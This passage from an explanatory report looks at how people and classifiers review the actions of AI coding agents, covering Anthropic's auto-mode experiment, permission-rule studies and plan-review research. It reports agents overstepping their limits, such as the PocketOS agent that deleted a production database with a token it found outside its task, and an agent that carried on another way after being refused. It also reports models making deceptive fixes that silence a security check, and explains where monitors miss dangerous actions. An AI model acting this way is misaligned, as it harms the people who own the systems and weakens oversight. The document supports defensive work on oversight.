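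Adding rules helps only partly, because each rule catches only the pattern it checks for. Alsaid and colleagues offer a short filter that searches a Terraform plan for access policies whose resource field is a bare `*`. By their count, it would flag all nine repairs in the disputed group. But it would miss `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which covers every storage bucket in the account.

They also recommend comparing what a policy permits before and after the change, using a tool such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. This is the better idea because rearranging the policy's text doesn't change the result of the comparison. Someone still has to decide whether the permissions are right.

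For other controls, the reviewer can usually state in one sentence what the rule is meant to ensure, then test that. If the disk should be encrypted, the reviewer can check in the cloud account whether a newly started server's disk is encrypted. If the flow log should help detect intruders, the reviewer can try a connection that the firewall should refuse and look for it in the log. These tests need a running system, so a team should do them on a test copy before the change reaches production.

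The agent's instructions should also state the purpose of the check, such as "Make sure rejected connections appear in the log." Alsaid and colleagues suspect that their models produced deceptive fixes partly because the prompt gave the warning without its purpose, though they haven't yet tested a prompt that includes it. Stating the purpose here would rule out the `"ACCEPT"` setting and give the reviewer a better test than whether the CKV2_AWS_11 warning has gone away.

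## Anthropic's test of permission prompts and what people approve

When an agent edits a firewall rule in a text file, the new rule takes effect only when a command applies it. Whether that command runs often depends on how someone answers a permission prompt. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw in permission prompts.

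Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the experiment while announcing that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. This change made the classifier the reviewer instead of the user, so Anthropic needed to show that the classifier was at least as good at reviewing as the user.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

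The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers stopped and how many only auto mode stopped. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
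| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On these figures, a team that runs a command only if both the classifier and a person allow it would stop 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have to answer every prompt in every session to stop those six additional commands.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands may look harmless to both people and the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could account for the gap.

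The comparison doesn't count false alarms. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real sessions, so its high score doesn't come from blocking everything.

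### Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had worried about permissions at first but found the requests much alike, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." In a follow-up survey of 107 respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and just under half said they read requests carefully.

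But even early on, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. On these figures, a team that cut its prompts to a few a day could still expect people to miss about five in six. The decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more careless testers, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap.

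*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show clearly enough what the command would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any Python script, which can do nearly anything. For these users, auto mode replaces little or no review, so the case for it is stronger than it would be from the experiment alone.

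### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may well be true, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they notice. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. The 13.6% figure is informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Nobody knows how many rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans people approved.

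People have many other reasons to reject a plan, and little is lost by doing so before work has started. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about why they had stepped in while an agent was working. Most had done so because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The question wasn't about plans specifically, but the same complaints apply to them. A developer who rejects several plans over the choice of a software library can still approve one that turns off the audit log.

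### Harm in sessions that Anthropic had already flagged

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and others run in auto mode. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. It occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

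Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The percentages therefore aren't rates of harm in ordinary use, and even comparing the two modes could mislead. In a hypothetical example, people run equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and 12 in each cause serious harm. If the pipeline flags all 24 of those sessions but flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, it might flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions in total. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, although the modes were equally safe.

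People also choose a mode to suit the job. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, and someone working on a live database has more opportunities to cause serious harm than someone tidying a test folder. The usage data is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Would people with something at stake do better?

The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk might be more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.

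Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action, ranging from internet access to reading secrets, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. For six of the seven types, developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

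People reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without looking closely can be sensible. People who use agents heavily may also hear about more incidents and approve more actions, though the link with awareness remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, having something to lose doesn't seem to make people read prompts. The experiment's 13.6% may be too low for developers at work, but the true figure would have to be six times as high to match the classifier's.

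Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It was defending a change of default, and it reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. It also chose the dangerous commands, so the 89% depends on how obvious they were. An independent team should repeat the experiment with less obvious commands. A favourable choice of commands could easily have affected the exact catch rate, though a gap of 75 percentage points would be hard to explain that way.

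### What auto mode doesn't review

Every dangerous action planted in the test was a single command, but security controls are often removed by editing a file. This matters because auto mode's classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, but skips edits to files inside the project, according to Anthropic's March post. It skips them because people can review them later in the project's version history.

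If an agent deletes a login check from an application, the classifier doesn't review the edit, so nobody checks it unless someone reviews the pull request. A team that has read about the 89% figure could easily assume that the classifier reviews such edits too.

The classifier is better suited to protecting controls that an agent changes by running commands. Its default rules block an agent from disabling logs, altering its own permissions or skipping safety checks on shared systems. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A tired person might have approved the command because it mentioned billing and a role, as expected.

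In the design described in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of commands. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. But without the output, the classifier doesn't get the list of changes that Terraform prints before applying them. At DataTalks.Club, the danger came from which state file was in the folder, and the command alone didn't show that.

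Auto mode might still have stopped `terraform destroy`, which is plainly destructive, but Grigorev had gone along with the agent's proposal, and the classifier could have taken that as authorisation. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so people do sometimes catch such actions in real work.

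### The 11% that got through

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent attempts ten such commands over a long job and the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one runs is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. At the testers' catch rate, at least one of the ten commands would almost certainly run. But he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Removing access works whether or not a reviewer notices the danger. For example, an agent with no credentials for the production database can't delete it.

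Anthropic tells customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally. In March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. The 13.6% catch rate in the experiment came from people answering prompts in the middle of other work. Anthropic's advice is about someone who sits down to examine one important change, and it is sound only if people do much better in that situation, which the experiment didn't test.

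### When people write their own rules

Letting people set permissions in advance is one way to spare them the prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or announcing online that the user was travelling.

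One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
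| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules had the least protection, though only their shortfall against the first group is statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

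It is unclear why these users approved more. Written rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan's data can't show whether that is true. Some approvals weren't really mistakes, since a user may welcome an assistant phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The better evidence of failure is that users approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

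"Never" rules, which settled a question in advance, stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. No task needed private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

The second group's results show that automatic review can also fail when it refers decisions to users. The model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users approved nearly half of them. Claude Code avoids this at first because its classifier blocks an action and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual prompts, so the user starts answering them just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier judged dangerous.

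### Keep approval, make it rarer, or replace it with rules

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want to keep human oversight but redesign it. They argue that supervising agents for long stretches wears down the skills that supervision needs, so companies should treat a reviewer's attention as scarce. An agent would finish a logical unit of work, a program would check whatever doesn't need judgement, and the reviewer would then see the work as one diff. Companies would rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

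Anthropic planted errors, which is a good idea for any team that relies on approvals, because the approval rate alone can't show whether anyone is reading. Mitchell and colleagues propose the full package but don't test whether it would raise the catch rate. Like Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security, who wants human approval only where a company absolutely needs it, they would replace dozens of small decisions with a few larger ones.

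Developers seem to want this as well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But larger decisions also require more reading, and fewer prompts alone would only return people to the 17% they managed early in a session. The case for larger decisions depends on whether people find more when they see a whole plan, which other experiments have tested.

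Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, favor rules enforced by ordinary code, so that the same action always gets the same answer. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot, for instance, created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner also want users to be able to change the rules later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed.

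Yan's experiment is a serious objection to rules that users write for themselves, but less so to rules that a company writes. Yan's participants had to guess what their rules would cover, whereas the owner of an audit log knows that no agent should ever switch it off in production and can write a rule forbidding it. According to Anthropic, such a rule holds in every Claude Code mode, including the one that skips prompts. A team can also require a prompt for a particular command, such as `terraform apply`, and leave the rest to auto mode.

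Blocking one command doesn't always prevent the result. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a man who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. So for actions that are always wrong, it's safer to remove the agent's access as well as blocking the command, as Willison suggests.

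That still leaves edits that are right in one case and wrong in another, such as giving one more team access to the payroll table. The control owner has to decide those, preferably with the diff open. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve infrastructure changes or destructive commands without reading them. That may only mean that careful people both inspect diffs and read what they approve, but a diff at least gives the reviewer something to check before answering the prompt.

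## Experiments on how well people review plans and finished work

Anthropic's testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, but they were answering prompts in the middle of other work. Someone reviewing a whole plan or finished work has more time and context. Several research teams have tested how well people find mistakes in that situation, though none tested security specialists. Their participants booked trips, built household budgets, checked web research and wrote short Python programs. The catch rates don't carry over to a review of firewall rules, but the reasons people missed mistakes are more likely to apply.

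### People trusted flawed plans as much as sound ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 crowd workers using an agent for six everyday tasks. This is an early result with an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is better evidence about the people than about today's agents.

The agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulated environment. One group of people could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

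The trust figures in the table come from the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, and the success rates come from the group that couldn't intervene at all.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
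| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. The researchers rated each plan and counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a plan rated perfect or distrusted any other. All four groups scored about 50%, the same as a person would by trusting all six plans.

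The last column shows a weakness in the measure. Trusting the flawed credit card plan usually led to the right result, because the agent paid the card correctly anyway. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request.

The currency task is the clearest test because its plan always failed unless someone changed it. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result. The step described exactly what the customer wanted, so people could find the flaw only by considering how the agent would carry it out.

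Editing improved the currency plan a little but made all three sound plans slightly worse. For the alarm, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Supervising the execution helped with the trip, where 22–23% of results were correct, compared with 3–6% without supervision. Across all six tasks, the groups got 47% to 56% of results right, and the differences weren't statistically reliable. People who took part in planning or execution found the work more demanding and felt less confident. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning, though only the trip results clearly support that.

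### People liked having a plan but seldom changed it

Current agents write better plans, and people still change few of them. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode that Microsoft was developing for Excel. Twenty-four spreadsheet users took part in February 2026. Each did one task with the plan mode and a similar one without it. Some built a budget and a schedule, and others picked a holiday and a film from large tables. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked clarifying questions, then proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps.

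Fourteen of the 24 people praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it directly. Ten people changed the first plan at all, including through requests in the chat. Planning added time (10.4 minutes per task compared with 8.8) and messages (5.3 compared with 3.6). People then sent fewer messages to correct the spreadsheet, and the agent generated about a third less text. The finished spreadsheets had much the same features either way, and nearly everyone was satisfied with both.

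These tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether people would notice a mistake in a plan. Those who left the plan alone may have agreed with it. People valued being able to edit the plan because it made them feel in control, whether or not they changed anything. The researchers call this "control without action". The feeling is harmless when the plan is a budget. An approval button can give the same feeling to someone who reviews changes to a company's access rules, but the feeling doesn't protect the company.

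People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers supplied 44% of the requirements they expressed in plan mode, while only about 8% came after they had read the plan. An agent that asks "Who outside payroll needs this table?" before planning will therefore probably learn more of the table owner's requirements than one that waits for comments on a draft. But Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agent's choice of questions steers people towards whatever it treats as important. An agent that is about to remove a control without mentioning it is unlikely to ask about that control.

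### Confident after checks that couldn't expose the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programs with a coding agent. For each person, the agent produced two correct programs, two that visibly failed automatic checks, and two with silent defects, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program.

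People readily dealt with the visible failures, which a comment pointed out, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They hadn't skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the required checks. The researchers traced how far each review got:

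| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most cases where people missed the defect, they never ran a check that could have exposed it. When they did run such a check, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases.

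In the billing task, a reasonable check could miss the defect. The program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version also ignored refunds. If a reviewer enters an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20, the defective program returns the correct total of $50. This checks whether the program ignores cancelled charges, but not whether it subtracts refunds. Entering an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would expose the defect, because the correct total is $0 and the program returns $50.

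Nine of the 12 people who were given the billing defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable program, where the agent had used `<=` instead of `<`, which merged classes that ran back to back. People were nearly as confident about the timetable (4.08 out of 5) as about the bill (4.50).

Some people asked the agent to check its own code. This can help, because agents often recognise their own flaws when asked. However, a reviewer who only asks the agent to "check" the code doesn't know which risks it examined, and may get the same reassuring answer whether the code is sound or defective. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters. The program failed a test of that requirement.

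To judge whether they have missed a defect, reviewers can learn more from asking "Did I look harder than I usually do?" than from asking "Am I sure?" People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect than on tasks where they missed it, and this held when the researchers compared the same person's two tasks. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

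In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They also accepted wrong assertions more quickly than they caught them (97 seconds compared with 123).

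Nine in ten of the people who judged one incorrect assertion thought it was correct. The assertion described a function that returns the items two lists share, each item once. If the first list contains 1 twice and the second contains it once, the function correctly returns one 1, but the assertion requires two. In follow-up sessions, programmers mostly used such counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who looks for a counterexample only when something seems wrong will rarely look for one when a mistake looks correct.

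### Clearer explanations, more confident mistakes

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers by adding comments to some of the assertions. Accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgement. People who saw comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were less accurate than people who saw complete comments, and more confident than people who saw no comment. This is worrying for silent removals, because a summary that omits a removed control is also incomplete but otherwise accurate.

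The way a tool displays an agent's steps has similar effects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and lists its actions with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the standard display while the agent worked. One task was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. Participants found the long list of steps repetitive and hard to come back to.

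The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A written summary linked each claim to evidence. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification.

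People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The agent's reason for running `terraform destroy` seemed logical to Grigorev too. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited the right website but can leave out that it read the wrong price there.

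For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record of the agent's steps. Another 12 people judged four answers with this new display and four with the standard one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught no more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each one.

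The new display did help people identify wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds compared with 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The size of that increase is uncertain because it is based on only 11 judgements per display. Still, speeding up reviews while making reviewers surer of their mistakes is a bad trade-off for security work.

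The check marks may explain part of the rise. The researchers marked a requirement as met if the agent's own record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong, so the green marks added no independent evidence. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A list of security controls has the same weakness if the agent fills in the "still in place" column. The list can help a reviewer decide what to test, but it is misleading if the reviewer relies on it instead of testing.

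The list of assumptions was more promising, and people liked it. In the aquarium example, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which changed the price. Making reviewers find the assumptions themselves may work even better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group first had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

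Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. People thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, although it worked less well. Doing both exercises may have been counterproductive, so a long questionnaire before each approval is probably a mistake. For a plan that opens a network port, one question could be enough: "What does this plan assume about who can already reach this server?"

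### Would security specialists do better?

Experienced reviewers would probably do better on familiar systems, but these experiments can't show by how much. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between programming experience and accuracy.

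A specialist has some advantages the participants lacked. Someone who has run the same login system for years knows which controls it should have, has tests from earlier changes, and will have to deal with the consequences of a bad approval. One participant said the programming tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

In other ways, the experiments were easier than a security review. Each program was a single function, and a written brief listed every requirement, including the one the agent had broken. In a security review, an agent may have silently removed a control that the task description never mentioned. The people who judged the browser agent's answers knew that some might be wrong, could search the web themselves and judged only one answer at a time. A real infrastructure plan may change a hundred resources, and most plans that reach a reviewer are sound.

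Feedback may help specialists as much as it seemed to help the programmers. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how well their programs had worked. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People were no more likely to add their own checks, but they more often recognised a defect when their checks revealed it. Practice may explain some of this gain. A team could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, and showing each reviewer what they missed.

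The feedback may need to be regular. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the common experience that a scare makes people careful for a short while.

### Choosing a check that a weakened control would fail

The billing example suggests a rule that doesn't depend on who took part in these experiments. Before running a check, the reviewer should work out what result to expect if the control is sound and what to expect if the agent has weakened it. If the two results are the same, the check won't show whether the control was weakened.

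Suppose a company locks an account after five wrong passwords, and an agent rewrites the login code. The old code counted wrong passwords for each account. The new code counts them separately for each computer that tries to log in to that account. An attacker with a thousand computers can now make four thousand guesses without locking the account. A reviewer might try any of these checks:

| Check | If the control is sound | If the agent weakened it |
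|---|---|---|
| Log in with the right password | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Try one wrong password | Refused | Refused |
| Look for the lockout function in the new code | Present | Present |
| Try five wrong passwords from one computer, then the right one | Locked | Locked |
| Try five wrong passwords from five computers, then the right one | Locked | Succeeds |

Only the last check distinguishes the two versions. The fourth check is the most tempting because it tests the right control and produces the message the reviewer hopes to see.

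If one in five such rewrites weakens the lockout, a check that every version passes leaves the risk of a weakened lockout at 20%. Running that check ten times wouldn't lower the risk, though the reviewer would probably feel much safer. If sound versions always pass a better check but weakened ones pass it only one time in ten, a pass reduces the risk to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%.

To find such a check, the reviewer can start from the control's purpose and list the ways the control could fail while everything still looked normal. Here, the purpose is to limit guesses against an account, wherever they come from, which suggests testing with guesses from the five computers. Writing down the expected result before running the check also helps. In five of the cases that Dissanayake and colleagues traced, people had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. A reviewer who has already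 written "locked" will find it harder to overlook a successful login.

An agent can save a lot of work by writing and running these checks. The reviewer should then have the agent run them on a test copy in which someone has deliberately weakened the lockout. A check that also passes on that copy is no use in deciding whether to approve the change.

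## When the agent does something the approved plan did not contain

A reviewer can check only the changes proposed to them, but an agent may meet a problem partway through its work and take a step nobody planned. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, took such a step and deleted the company's production database in nine seconds.

### The founder's account and the hosting company's

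In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system used for testing. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access as a password does for a person. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. With a single request to Railway, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database. Crane writes that the backups stored with the volume were also deleted, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old.

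When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what led to it, though this one fits the other facts. The agent also quoted one of its instructions, which banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Nothing enforced that instruction, and it didn't cover requests to a hosting company.

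Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the request and the token, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But Crane says every Railway token has full powers, whereas Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

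Both have a point. The narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production storage.

The two also differ about the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies off-site in case of disaster. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything, and he had spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says the company restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane agrees. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that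 deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Railway's control panel already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. This is a good safeguard because it works regardless of who sends the request or why, but someone has to notice the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes. A team that loses a rarely used archive on a Friday evening may not look for it until Monday, after the 48 hours are over.

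### Why reviewing the task wouldn't have revealed the deletion

Neither account mentions a plan that Crane approved. A plan would probably not have helped, because the agent chose to delete the volume only after it encountered the mismatch. A plan written beforehand would have described work in staging, and a careful reviewer would have been right to approve it. At DataTalks.Club, by contrast, Grigorev saw the agent's proposal to run the destroy command and agreed to it.

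Crane could have reviewed the agent's access in advance by asking which credentials were on the machine and what each one allowed. Several limits would have stopped the deletion or reduced the damage even if no one had foreseen it.

| Limit | Effect at PocketOS | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No production credentials where the agent works | The agent has no token to use | Someone has to find every forgotten copy |
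| A token that can only manage domains | Railway refuses the deletion | Railway's ordinary tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, aren't limited by type of action |
| A confirmation sent to a person's phone | The deletion waits for an answer | The person may approve it without reading |
| Delayed deletion | Crane can undo it | Nobody may notice in time |
| A recent backup in a separate account | Crane can restore most of the data | Changes since the last copy are lost |

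Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete. One of his examples, making the sender type the volume's name, wouldn't work because an agent can type it too. A message to a phone is better, especially if it identifies the volume as production storage, because that would have contradicted the guess that led to the deletion.

### Developers who treat the plan as a record of the work

If agents can depart from their plans, someone has to compare the finished work with what was approved, but developers don't always do so. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. Some developers, of whom the researchers cite five, assumed that an agent's work would match its plan and judged the result by how good the plan seemed. One of them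 looked at the plan and raised any objections, but said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between."

The habit saves time because a plan is much shorter than the code, and many developers had helped draft the plan and so already understood it. The developers also rarely watched the agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair for the small tasks these developers mostly handed over. Some developers were stricter, and one read and approved every line. The study included only 17 interviews, mostly at one company, so it can't show how common the habit is, but it identifies an assumption that other researchers have tested.

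### How closely agents follow a plan

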